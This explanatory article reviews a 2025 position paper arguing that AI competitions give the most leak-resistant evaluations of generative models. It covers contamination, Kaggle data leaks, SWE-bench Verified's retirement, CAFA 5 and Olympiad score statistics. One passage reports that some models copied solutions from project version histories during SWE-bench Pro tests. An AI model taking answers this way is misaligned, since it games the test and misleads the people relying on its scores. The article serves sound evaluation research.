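# AI Competitions as the Gold Standard for Evaluating Generative AI: The 2025 Position Paper by Sculley and Colleagues

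## What the paper claims and how its argument runs

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or a few hundred software bugs with programs that check whether a repair works. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the publisher releases the test items once and everybody reuses them. This is risky for generative models, which produce text, code or images, because they learn from enormous collections of material, much of it from the internet, and those collections may include the test items.

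Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that this risk is now the hardest problem in evaluating generative AI and that AI competitions are already the best answer to it. They use the term "AI competition" to mean a task with an objective scoring rule that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. Ten of the eleven authors list Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, as their affiliation, and a note on Sculley's entry reads "Work done at Kaggle", so the authors have an interest in the conclusion.

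The paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv on 1 May 2025. On 16 July, Sculley and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in a fifteen-minute talk that opened *Oral 4B Positions*, a session on the evaluation of generative AI. A position paper argues for what a field should do, while an ordinary research paper reports completed work. ICML told reviewers to judge whether a position deserved a wider hearing, regardless of whether they agreed with it, so acceptance does not show that they were persuaded. Sculley and colleagues write about how to measure what models can do and do not discuss safety tests.

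### Holdout sets and how they fail

Suppose an engineer wants to build a spam filter and has 10,000 emails, each marked as spam or not spam. The engineer trains a model on 8,000 of them and keeps the other 2,000 as a holdout set, which is test data that the model is not trained on. This division is called a train-test split. If the filter sorts 95% of the holdout emails correctly, the engineer expects it to do about as well on next month's mail.

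The engineer is counting on generalization, the ability to do well on examples outside the training data. A filter that had only memorized its 8,000 training emails would score perfectly on those and badly on the rest. This failure is called overfitting, which the holdout set reveals. The reasoning depends on the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. If that assumption holds and the filter's true accuracy is 95%, its measured score on 2,000 test emails will be off by more than one percentage point only about one time in twenty.

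Leakage is any flaw in an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. If the engineer forgot to remove each email's folder name, the filter could look for the word "junk". Contamination is the form of leakage in which test items appear in the training data. If one advertisement went to 300 customers and copies ended up in both the training and test data, the filter would be tested on emails it had already memorized.

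Even a clean holdout set can become unreliable if the engineer uses it too often. Suppose the engineer builds 200 versions of the filter, scores each on the same 2,000 emails and keeps the one with the best score. Even if all 200 were equally good and made their mistakes independently, luck alone would make the winner look more than a percentage point better than it is. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. It can happen even when no test email enters the training data, because the engineer learns about the test set through the scores.

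### The argument for competitions

A spam filter takes in one email and assigns it one of two labels. Sculley and colleagues argue that generative models do not fit that pattern. Their possible inputs and outputs are nearly unbounded, and many requests have no single right answer to score against. What a model has already written also becomes part of the context for what it writes next, so successive examples are no longer independent.

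When there is no stable distribution to sample from, a good score on a sample is much weaker evidence that a model will handle the next request well. Sculley and colleagues conclude that generative models should be judged by novelty-based evaluation, in which no test item is too similar to anything the model has encountered before.

This requirement is stricter than the old one. In the email example, a test message that closely resembles a training message is fair, because next month's spam will resemble last month's too. Under novelty-based evaluation, the same resemblance disqualifies the item. The new requirement is also harder to check. A familiar algebra problem with the numbers changed could reasonably count as a new task or as a repeat. Novelty also depends on everything the model has been trained on, which outsiders seldom know in full and which even the developer may struggle to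 search.

Someone therefore has to ensure that the test is new, and leakage, a nuisance in the older setting, becomes the main danger. Sculley and colleagues adopt a strict rule under which a test counts as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model "over the wire", meaning over a network. The second condition has larger consequences because many leading models run only on their developers' servers. Evaluators reach these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Every question they send therefore reaches the developer's machines, where it could end up in the training data for the next model.

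The rule is a precaution, needed because evaluators cannot check whether developers train on their questions. It does not require evidence that any developer does so. Followed strictly, it means that a private test can be used only once on a hosted model.

If all this is right, no published static benchmark can be robust, because publishing the test leaks it. Robustness here means how well an evaluation's result withstands leakage. A model whose training ended before the benchmark appeared can still take it fairly, provided that it cannot look up the answers during the test. But the benchmark becomes less trustworthy with each later generation of models.

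The argument conflicts with reproducibility, which scientists are reluctant to give up. Static benchmarks are highly reproducible because others can rerun the same evaluation and get the same result, but the test items they need to do this are also the ones that leak. Sculley and colleagues prioritize robustness over reproducibility. They want to replace fixed tests with repeatable procedures, in which organizers produce fresh tasks in the same way each time and run them under the same rules.

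A competition is a procedure of this kind. The teams all attempt the unseen tasks in the same period, so nobody's attempt can spoil the test for a later entrant. Organizers also have years of practice at defending against cheats. Sculley made an earlier form of this case in *Empirical Rigor at Scale*, a talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, which described how defenses against cheats also keep honest researchers from fooling themselves. This is probably the proposal's most persuasive idea, because a developer who trains on a benchmark by accident gets the same inflated score as one who does it on purpose, and a defense that stops deliberate training on the benchmark will usually stop accidental training too.

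Sculley and colleagues recommend that the field treat competitions as its gold standard for empirical rigor and make much more use of their results, including through meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many contests. They want evaluators to move from static benchmarks to renewable streams of new tasks. They also propose a standard that would bar API providers from training on evaluation data. If providers kept to it, and outsiders could verify this so that evaluators didn't have to trust the developer, evaluators could relax the over-the-wire rule and use a private test more than once.

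### Two studies that found little harm from reuse

Long before generative AI, researchers worried that reusing the same tests would make the results less reliable, but two groups that looked for this effect in 2019 found surprisingly little of it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs on which researchers had been competing for about a decade. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new images came from the same sources, and human labelers followed the original instructions. They then tested a wide range of existing models on the new images.

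Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model on the original test went from 83% to 72%. At first sight this looks like ten years of adaptive overfitting coming to light. Recht and colleagues separated three possible causes:

- an adaptivity gap, if researchers had tuned their models to the old test items;
- a distribution gap, if the new images differed systematically from the old ones;
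- random sampling error, which at these sizes comes to about one point either way.

Sampling error was too small to explain the drop. To tell the other two explanations apart, the group compared many models. If tuning to the old test were to blame, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most tuning behind them, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so two models that had scored 90% and 95% would score about 79% and 88% on the new images, and the gap between them would grow from five points to more than eight. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either test.

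The remaining possible cause was the images themselves. For ImageNet, the group had asked online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, and recorded how many workers picked each one. Models scored about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test when the new test set used the pictures workers chose most often, and about 12 points lower when it matched the original's selection rates. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of candidates. The group attributes the drop to slightly harder images, but grants that it cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

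The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, used Kaggle's own records to compare public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. During a competition, entrants see the public leaderboard, which scores their submissions on one part of the test data. The private leaderboard, which decides the winners, uses another part and stays hidden until the end. If entrants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

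In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, most average differences between public and private scores were within two points of zero, and they were positive about as often as negative. Five contests had larger gaps. One had split its data in a way that broke the IID assumption, and the other four had very small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests, the gap was at most about one point. A finer statistical test found more disagreement between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially near the top, so there was probably some overfitting, but it was small even in a contest with 35,000 submissions.

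Sculley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that rank order holds up under reuse, which slightly overstates what it found. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and deliberately left out rank changes, because a trivial change in score can move an entrant down many places when hundreds are nearly tied. They do say that overfitting did not change which submissions ranked among the top, but that is a weaker claim.

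Sculley and colleagues argue that generative models are different because of the features already described, above all contamination. Contamination involves a different mechanism from the one at work in the two 2019 studies. In both studies, the model builders could look at the test items (Kaggle hands them out with the labels removed), but they normally trained their models on separate data and used the test to score the models and choose between them.

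A score gives very little information about any single test item, but contamination puts the item itself into the training data, often with its answer. The 2019 results are good evidence that people can reuse a test for years without ruining it, as long as the test stays out of the training data. They don't show that the test is still reliable for models that may have trained on it.

The ImageNet result also raises a difficulty for the paper's proposal to replace fixed tests with a repeatable procedure. Recht and colleagues carefully repeated a well-documented procedure, and accuracies still moved by more than ten points. Readers should expect similar shifts between rounds of a competition. Rankings within one round may be sound, but a rise in scores from one year to the next could come from better models or easier tasks.

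### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Nine months after the paper appeared, its premise that contamination happens to important benchmarks gained strong support. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and developers came to report scores on it as a standard measure. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores. It gave two reasons, which call for different remedies.

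One issue was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each problem to test what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given them away. The transcripts prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no overall figure.

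The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. The tests for one problem called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer working from the bug report would have had no reason to choose.

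Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve the tasks without remembering the answer, but a model that has seen the original fix knows the arbitrary name a test requires and passes, which raises its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on a later version of the software for a detail that the problem left out. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

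OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes had found less contamination. The next day, an independent auditor who had reviewed 100 of its problems objected in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that many of the tests barely checked the required behavior. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. This is leakage but not contamination, because the models found the answers during the test.

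The episode supports what Sculley and colleagues say about published tests, but competitions are designed to solve only half of the problem. Their definition requires an objective scoring rule, and SWE-bench had one, because code either passes the tests or fails them. For dozens of problems, that rule was wrong. Fresh tasks can have the same defect, and outsiders have had less time to find it.

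## Building a test that entrants cannot have seen

Even with a sound scoring rule, an organizer has to keep the answers from entrants. Answers can leak through clues in the data files or through models' earlier exposure to the test items. It makes sense to look for clues first, because they can spoil even a brand-new test.

### Checking the data for clues

Sculley and colleagues take their examples from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In *SETI Breakthrough Listen* (2021), entrants had to find the radio-telescope recordings that contained a simulated alien signal. The organizers had processed the recordings in order of their labels and had not reset the timestamps on the files, so entrants could use the timestamps to tell which recordings contained a signal.

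The same contest had a subtler leak. The organizers generated the signals with software and added them to real background recordings, and they tried to match the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. But the signal code used FP16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about three significant digits, while the background data used FP32, which keeps about seven. The lower precision slightly changed the average and spread of the recordings with a signal, so entrants could identify those recordings from that difference alone.

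In the *TalkingData AdTracking Fraud Detection* competition (2018), row order revealed information about the labels. When several events had the same timestamp, the file listed those with a negative label before those with a positive one. An entrant who noticed this could raise the predicted probability for the last rows in each group.

Shuffling the rows prevents that leak but can cause another. In *Predict AI Model Runtime* (2023), entrants ranked items by running time in five subsets of the data. A computer's shuffle depends on a starting number called the seed, and the same seed rearranges two lists of equal length in the same way. The organizers had used the same seed for two of the subsets, and teams found they could raise their scores by applying the order from one subset to the other.

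In *LANL Earthquake Prediction* (2019), the leak came from a research paper outside the contest files. The paper described the test set with summary statistics and a graph, and a few teams found and used it. An entrant who knows the average of the hidden values, for example, can shift every prediction so that the averages match.

An organizer can catch many such leaks by training a simple model only on information that should be useless, such as file names, file sizes, timestamps and row numbers. If the model does better than guessing, that information is leaking the answers. Training a model on the average and spread of each file would probably have exposed the FP16 problem. Shared seeds, published descriptions, old copies of the data, and near-duplicates between the training and test sets need separate checks. People also need to inspect medical images. Sculley and colleagues mention pictures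 in which somebody had drawn a circle around the suspicious patch of skin.

No organizer will anticipate every leak. Sculley and colleagues argue that with thousands of teams searching, someone soon finds and reports any that remain. That is plausible for obvious leaks, but a team that finds a subtle one has a reason to keep quiet until the prizes are awarded.

### Running the entries offline

Even a test with clean files is compromised if a model has already learned their contents. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They describe four defenses, which organizers usually combine.

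One way to do this is a code competition, in which entrants submit a program or model and the host runs it on hidden data, on a machine with no network connection. The test items never reach the entrants or any developer's server, and the program cannot look up answers online. The host can therefore run the same hidden items on every entry without breaking the over-the-wire rule. The host still has to clear the machine of answers, such as the version histories that some models copied from on SWE-bench Pro.

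The main drawback is that entrants must hand over the whole system. Companies that sell access to their best models rarely do this, so code competitions mostly compare models that anyone can download. A typical example is ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), which rewarded the best programs for playing unfamiliar video games. One of the top three ran Qwen 3.6 27B and the other two ran Gemma-4-31B, both small enough for the contest's machines. The host's hardware also limits entries. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's winning entry in the AI Mathematical Olympiad had five hours and four L4 graphics chips for 50 problems.

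Cutting off network access also does nothing about contamination, which the other three defenses address by making sure the items, or at least the answers, are new.

### Asking for answers that nobody has yet: CAFA 5

An organizer can set questions whose answers are still unknown when the contest closes. Sculley and colleagues call this prospective ground truth and give the example of CAFA, the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation. Biologists know the sequences of a great many proteins whose functions they have not yet determined. CAFA asks teams to predict these functions, then waits for laboratories to find some of them.

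The fifth round, CAFA 5, ran on Kaggle and drew 1,625 teams. Submissions were scheduled to run from 17 April to 21 August 2023. Over the following months, curators added newly established protein functions to the databases, and CAFA planned its final evaluation for about January 2024. Only proteins that had gained a function in the meantime counted toward the score. Nobody could know in advance which ones those would be, so the test list included about 141,000 proteins.

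Teams chose functions from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that runs from broad terms to narrow ones, and gave each prediction a confidence score. *CAFA-evaluator* (2023) describes the official scoring program. It compares the predictions with the new annotations at many confidence thresholds. Suppose that a protein turns out to have four functions, and that a team lists five functions above a threshold of 0.5, three of them correct. The team's precision, the share of its predictions that are right, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true functions that it found, is 3/4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

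F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so the evaluators report the highest F1 across thresholds. To make the score fairer, the program adds the broader terms above each narrow one to both the predictions and the correct answers, so a team that predicts the right family of functions but the wrong member earns partial credit. It can also give more weight to specific terms, because a protein's very general functions are easy to guess.

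*ProtBoost* (2024) came second on this modified F1 with 0.58240, ahead of third and fourth places at 0.57276 and 0.56245. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, found that accuracy had improved on every method from the earlier rounds. They attribute this partly to protein language models and predicted 3D structures, and partly to the growing number of experimental annotations, which gave later teams more data to learn from.

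A function can be new to the database even though a laboratory published the experiment before the deadline, so an entrant or a language model could have read about it. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues therefore also examined performance on a strict set of annotations that nobody had published. An organizer who relies on prospective ground truth should plan for the same check and record both when each answer first became public and when it entered the database.

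Waiting for answers also has drawbacks. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAFA*, point out that CAFA usually collects new annotations for only four to six months. If a laboratory confirms a prediction after that, the team has already lost points for it. Rounds take place only about every three years. The closing date for CAFA 6 was 2 February 2026, according to clist.by's *Standings CAFA 6 Protein Function Prediction*. Detailed analysis takes even longer. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, reported on CAFA 4 about six years after it ran.

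Phan and colleagues have built a server, LAFA, to shorten the wait. Developers submit their methods as containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The server runs them offline and rescores the predictions with each new database release, about every eight weeks, so a prediction that looked wrong in one period can be credited in a later one. The first trial tested three methods and four simple baselines on 7,401 proteins. The operators ran the methods after the answers had come in, so the trial was fair only because the containers were offline and their training data was older than the answers.

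The test is no longer prospective once its answers are public. The creators of a rebuilt CAFA 5 dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, warn that current database entries may include descriptions of function written after the contest closed. Anyone who reuses the test with those entries risks giving the model the answers.

### Writing new tasks

Many subjects have no open questions whose answers will soon be known. In mathematics, organizers can instead commission new problems, as the AI Mathematical Olympiad did from an international team of mathematicians. If the problems stay private until the contest, no model can have memorized them.

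Writing new problems takes expert time, which the organizer has to pay for in every round. Authors can also reuse a familiar trick without noticing, which makes the problem easier than intended for a model that has seen the trick elsewhere. Searching for similar published problems reduces this risk but cannot remove it. The organizer should also have people who did not write the problems solve them independently, since the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified missed faulty tests.

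Evaluators can save effort by using problems that somebody else has just written. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 language models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions for humans held in 2025. It found that the models had improved substantially, but it also confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. The method works only while the problems are newer than the models, so evaluators have to test soon after each competition.

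### Collecting the data after the deadline: the WSDM Cup

Where people produce suitable data every day, the organizer can collect the test data after submissions close. Teams in CAFA 5 had the questions but not the answers, whereas with this method even the questions do not exist until after the deadline.

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, used this design for its 2025 cup, which Kaggle hosted with $50,000 in prizes. Entrants built models to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Such a model, called an auto-rater, could replace some of the human judges developers now need to compare chatbots. Asking an existing chatbot to judge works less well because chatbots tend to favor longer answers, their own answers and whichever answer they see first. The training data came from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

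The contest ran from 18 November 2024 to 3 February 2025. The organizers then scored the final models on conversations from after the deadline, and the conference scheduled the award ceremony for 10–14 March. The wait was therefore about five weeks, compared with about five months for CAFA 5, because people vote on chatbots much faster than laboratories study proteins.

The score was accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picked the answer that the voter had preferred. One entrant in 361st place scored 0.68, according to clist.by, a website that tracks programming contests. Random guessing would score about 0.50 if every comparison has a winner. The highest achievable score is well below 1.00 because two people often disagree about the same pair of answers, and no model can match both.

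An earlier contest on the same subject, Arena's *Predicting Human Preference with $100,000 in Prizes*, offered entrants 55,000 conversations for training and promised to score them on a hidden set of 25,000. An organizer has to guard a hidden set like that for as long as the contest runs. The later design avoids this problem by testing entrants on conversations that have not yet taken place.

New conversations may also differ from old ones, just as the new ImageNet photographs differed from the originals. Visitors in February may ask about different things than visitors in November, or see answers from newer chatbots, so a lower score on the new conversations does not prove that an auto-rater overfitted.

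The organizer also has to freeze the entries while the data comes in. The Konwinski Prize, a contest in repairing software, froze its entries for three months, which is a long time when better models appear every few weeks. An organizer can freeze a model only if it holds a copy. A company can update a model it hosts at any time, so an organizer who wants to include one should test it in a single short session and then retire the questions.

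### Two designs that stop short of a competition

Some evaluators write new questions once and keep them private for years. Sculley and colleagues give several examples of these unreleased holdout sets, including ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). This keeps the questions off the internet, but testing a hosted model still sends them to its developer's servers. Many developers let customers turn off storage of their requests. The evaluator must then trust the developer to keep that policy and every researcher involved to choose the right setting every time. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, so they have to trust the evaluator as well.

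Even when a benchmark has private questions, its scores may come from questions that entrants could have seen. Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions in 2025 and held back a separate set, so most of its quoted scores come from the public questions. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Readers should find out who has seen a private test before relying on it.

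FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers are supported by a document it is given, has a more open design. Its creators publish half of the questions and keep the other half private. If the halves are equally difficult and a model scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the private half, it has probably trained on the public questions. Outsiders can also run the public half themselves. The comparison fails if the private half leaks too, because both scores then rise.

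ARC-AGI has moved closest to a competition. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, scored its 2025 Kaggle contest on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning team solved 24.0% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, and nobody claimed the grand prize. Because entrants worked under the contest's limits, these scores are a poor guide to how larger hosted models would do on the same puzzles. The 2026 contest with ARC-AGI-3 again combined hidden tasks with offline entries, which removes the need to trust a model's developer. One of the winners in June said that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, which suggests that practice on the public games reveals little about the hidden ones.

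Refreshed benchmarks replace their questions often enough that models don't have time to train on them. LiveBench draws on recent news articles and research papers, and LiveCodeBench on recent programming problems. If every question is dated, an evaluator can score a model only on questions newer than its training data. The old questions can then be made public, which restores some reproducibility. LiveBench also withholds its newest questions.

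Sculley and colleagues object that even recent material from the internet fails their rule. They also note that upkeep is expensive, that many fields have no steady supply of new material, and that a changing test makes scores hard to compare over time. These are fair points, but the first matters less when a new question is written about a public source. A question written this week about an article from last week can leak only to a model that trained on the article or can search for it.

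Sculley and colleagues also list SWE-bench among the benchmarks that update their tests frequently, which appears to be a mistake. New bug reports keep coming, but SWE-bench, the older benchmark behind SWE-bench Verified, was published as a fixed set of 2,294 problems. The paper later calls the Konwinski Prize a "contamination-free version" of SWE-bench, which would hardly be necessary if SWE-bench were updated frequently. Organizers should check when a benchmark last changed before treating it as fresh.

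The choice of defense depends mostly on where new answers can come from and how long the organizer can wait for them.

| Kind of task | Suitable defense | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting facts that researchers will soon establish | Prospective ground truth | Slow, and some correct predictions go unconfirmed |
| Predicting or handling something people produce daily, such as votes or bug reports | Data collected after the deadline | New data may differ from the training data |
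| Problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics | Newly written tasks, run offline | Expert time, faulty items and familiar tricks |
| Puzzles or games that are costly to make | Unreleased holdout set, run offline | Excludes most commercial models |
| Regular comparison of hosted models | Refreshed benchmark with the newest items withheld | Trust in developers, and difficulty that changes over time |

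## What two competitions measured, and how to read their scores

Sculley and colleagues offer the Konwinski Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad as blueprints for leak-proof evaluation. They are not neutral about either contest. Sculley, then Kaggle's chief executive, was on stage when the Konwinski Prize's founder announced it, and Kaggle's citations for the second and third Olympiad contests list Sculley as an author. Both contests kept their test items away from entrants, so high scores are unlikely to come from memorized answers, but they are still easy to misread.

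### The Konwinski Prize and its 7.5%

At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score more than 90% on a contamination-free version of SWE-bench. He wanted to know how the leaderboard would change if the test were secret.

Entrants had to use open-source code and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Submissions for the first round closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams, as Konwinski reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. The entries stayed frozen for three months while the organizers gathered new issues (bug reports and requests) from the code-hosting site GitHub. Kaggle then ran the entries on these issues offline.

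The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, scored 7.5% and received $50,000. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* summarized this as "top AI models solved just 7.5% of coding tasks". ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*, which credits TechCrunch, compared the score with the best results then reported on SWE-bench, which were 75% on the Verified set and 34% on the full set.

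The 75% and 7.5% scores come from different systems, so the drop between them does not isolate the effect of contamination. The open-weight rule excluded the top AI models, and Digital Watch itself notes that the prize was aimed at smaller models. The entries were also older, because they were frozen in March while the field was improving quickly. The best SWE-bench score had been 55% when Konwinski announced the prize, according to Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*.

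The issues differed too. The full set never had the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. Both sets are public and come from the same projects, so contamination is a poor explanation for the 41-point gap between their top scores. Screening probably explains much of it, along with differences in which systems developers chose to test on each set. Konwinski's team adapted the pipeline that produced the full set, so the full set's 34% is a fairer comparison than Verified's 75%.

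Large commercial models also did badly on some alternatives to SWE-bench. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an evaluation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 20.23% of the issues, GPT-4.1 18.54% and o3-mini 15.94%, and suggests from these low scores that SWE-bench may overstate what models can do. Harder issues could explain the scores, but small models and weak hardware cannot.

The scoring rule may also differ. SWE-bench reports the share of problems solved. Konwinski's two announcements do not give a formula for the prize, and some contests subtract points for wrong answers so that entrants will skip problems they cannot solve. Suppose a program is given 100 issues, fixes 15, submits faulty repairs for 8 and skips the rest. It would score 15% on SWE-bench, but 7% under a rule that it lost a point for each faulty repair. Press reports describe the 7.5% as a share of problems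 solved, but comparing it with another benchmark still requires checking the contest's rules first.

Running the winning program on SWE-bench Verified, with the same machine and scoring rule, would be a better test of contamination. If it solved 10% there, most of the drop from 75% would come from the choice of systems. If it solved 50%, most of the drop would come from contamination or from easier problems in SWE-bench Verified. The organizers could separate the two by comparing old and new issues of similar difficulty from the same projects. OpenAI later found good evidence that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, but the Konwinski Prize results cannot show how much that memorization raised scores.

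The 7.5% score supports a narrower conclusion, that in spring 2025 none of 616 teams could get a downloadable model running on Kaggle's hardware to score higher on new issues. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the low score, since it was the best result among so many teams. Konwinski wrote that the next phase was already in preparation, but there appears to be no published result from a later round.

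### Three years of Olympiad scores

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) has held three contests, called progress prizes, on Kaggle. The winning entry solved 29 of 50 problems in 2024. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA won with 34 out of 50, against more than 2,200 other teams.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives 46 as the top leaderboard score for 2026. This number should count as provisional until AIMO's final ranking confirms it, because Nitarach was an entrant writing in April, calls it a leaderboard score but lists winners' scores for the two earlier years, and elsewhere writes "46+". The exact score mattered to whoever was in first place, since the reward for reaching 47 was $1,589,248, according to a forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*.

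The contest also appears to have become harder. NVIDIA describes the 2025 problems as national-olympiad level, and Nitarach describes the 2026 problems as matching the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. But entrants in 2026 had a more powerful chip, an H100 instead of four L4s, and much better open models to start from. The rise from 34 to 46 therefore reflects both better models and better hardware.

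### How much of a score is luck

Fifty problems make a small test. If we treat them as a sample from all the problems that AIMO might have set, and assume that an entry's results on them are independent, the standard error of a score is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.68 × 0.32) ≈ 3.3 problems,

where n is the number of problems and p is the share solved, here 34/50. The winning system of 2025 could easily have scored anywhere from 28 to 40 on another set of equally hard problems. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 winners is 5 problems, with a standard error of about 4.8, so those two scores alone are weak evidence of progress. The later rise from 34 to 46, if confirmed, is about three standard errors and much harder to put down to luck.

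Choosing the best of many entries also overstates the winner's ability, as it did with the 200 spam filters. If 1,000 equally able teams each had a 60% chance of solving any problem, and their results were independent, they would average 30 out of 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The best of them would score 40 or 41.

In a real contest the effect is smaller, because all teams face the same problems. Some problems are easy for every team and others are too hard for all of them, so luck affects fewer results. Suppose every team solves 20 of the problems, no team solves another 10, and each team has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the last 20. The average is still 30, but the standard deviation falls to about 2.2 and the best of 1,000 teams scores about 37.

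Nitarach's records from the 2026 contest show the same thing in practice. Nitarach submitted the same system, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, 21 times. The system attempted each problem eight times, with some randomness in each attempt, and chose an answer by weighted vote. The 21 scores averaged 39.3 and ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. This is smaller than the 2.9 given by the formula above because the problems stayed the same and only the randomness in each run changed the score.

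A prediction of how the system would do on 50 new problems has an error of about 3 problems either way. For a comparison with a rival on the same 50 problems, the relevant figure is the run-to-run spread of 1.7. If the rival's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4, so a lead of fewer than five problems could be luck.

Entrants who forget this can mistake a lucky run for an improvement. Nitarach tried telling the model to write code first and scored 41, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34. Resubmitting the unchanged system was a better strategy. Nitarach compares each submission to a lottery ticket. Each run had about a 5.6% chance of reaching a score of 42, so a team that used all 42 of its submissions this way would have had about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once.

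Kaggle's hidden final set removes much of the benefit of making many submissions, because luck on the public problems does not carry over. The winner may still have been lucky on the final problems. NVIDIA's 2025 entry did better on the final set than on the public one, which the company takes as a sign that its model generalizes. That is good evidence against serious overfitting, but we should expect some improvement from any winner, since the final ranking favors teams that were lucky on that set.

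### Whether a thousand teams are a thousand attempts

Sculley and colleagues define a competition partly by the independence of its teams. They argue that when hundreds or thousands of teams pursue different ideas in parallel, the results amount to a reproduction in real time. The strength of this argument depends on what the teams have in common, and teams in the Olympiad share a lot.

Nitarach's system used an unmodified open model and a pipeline that started from another entrant's public code. Many other entries also built on existing work. NVIDIA trained its 2025 winner on millions of worked solutions, but it started from the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Base and got most of the solutions from two other open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

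The choice of model also mattered much more than anything Nitarach did with it. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b cut the average from 39.3 to 31.0 with the same number of attempts. Most prompt changes moved the score by two or three problems, usually down, and none reliably raised it. If many teams choose the same model, their rankings will depend mainly on luck, plus whatever small improvements they have found. The best of a thousand runs like Nitarach's would score about 45, only one below the reported 46.

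A standard formula shows what shared errors cost. If N attempts have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6. Applied to a whole contest, the same correlation would make 1,000 entries worth about 3.3. Adding teams would make the average score look more precise without correcting for a weakness that all of them had inherited. If the shared model is bad at geometry and the test is full of geometry, everyone's score falls together. Contamination can be shared as well. When a popular model has already seen something close to a test problem, every team that builds on it gains, and comparing their entries will not expose the leak.

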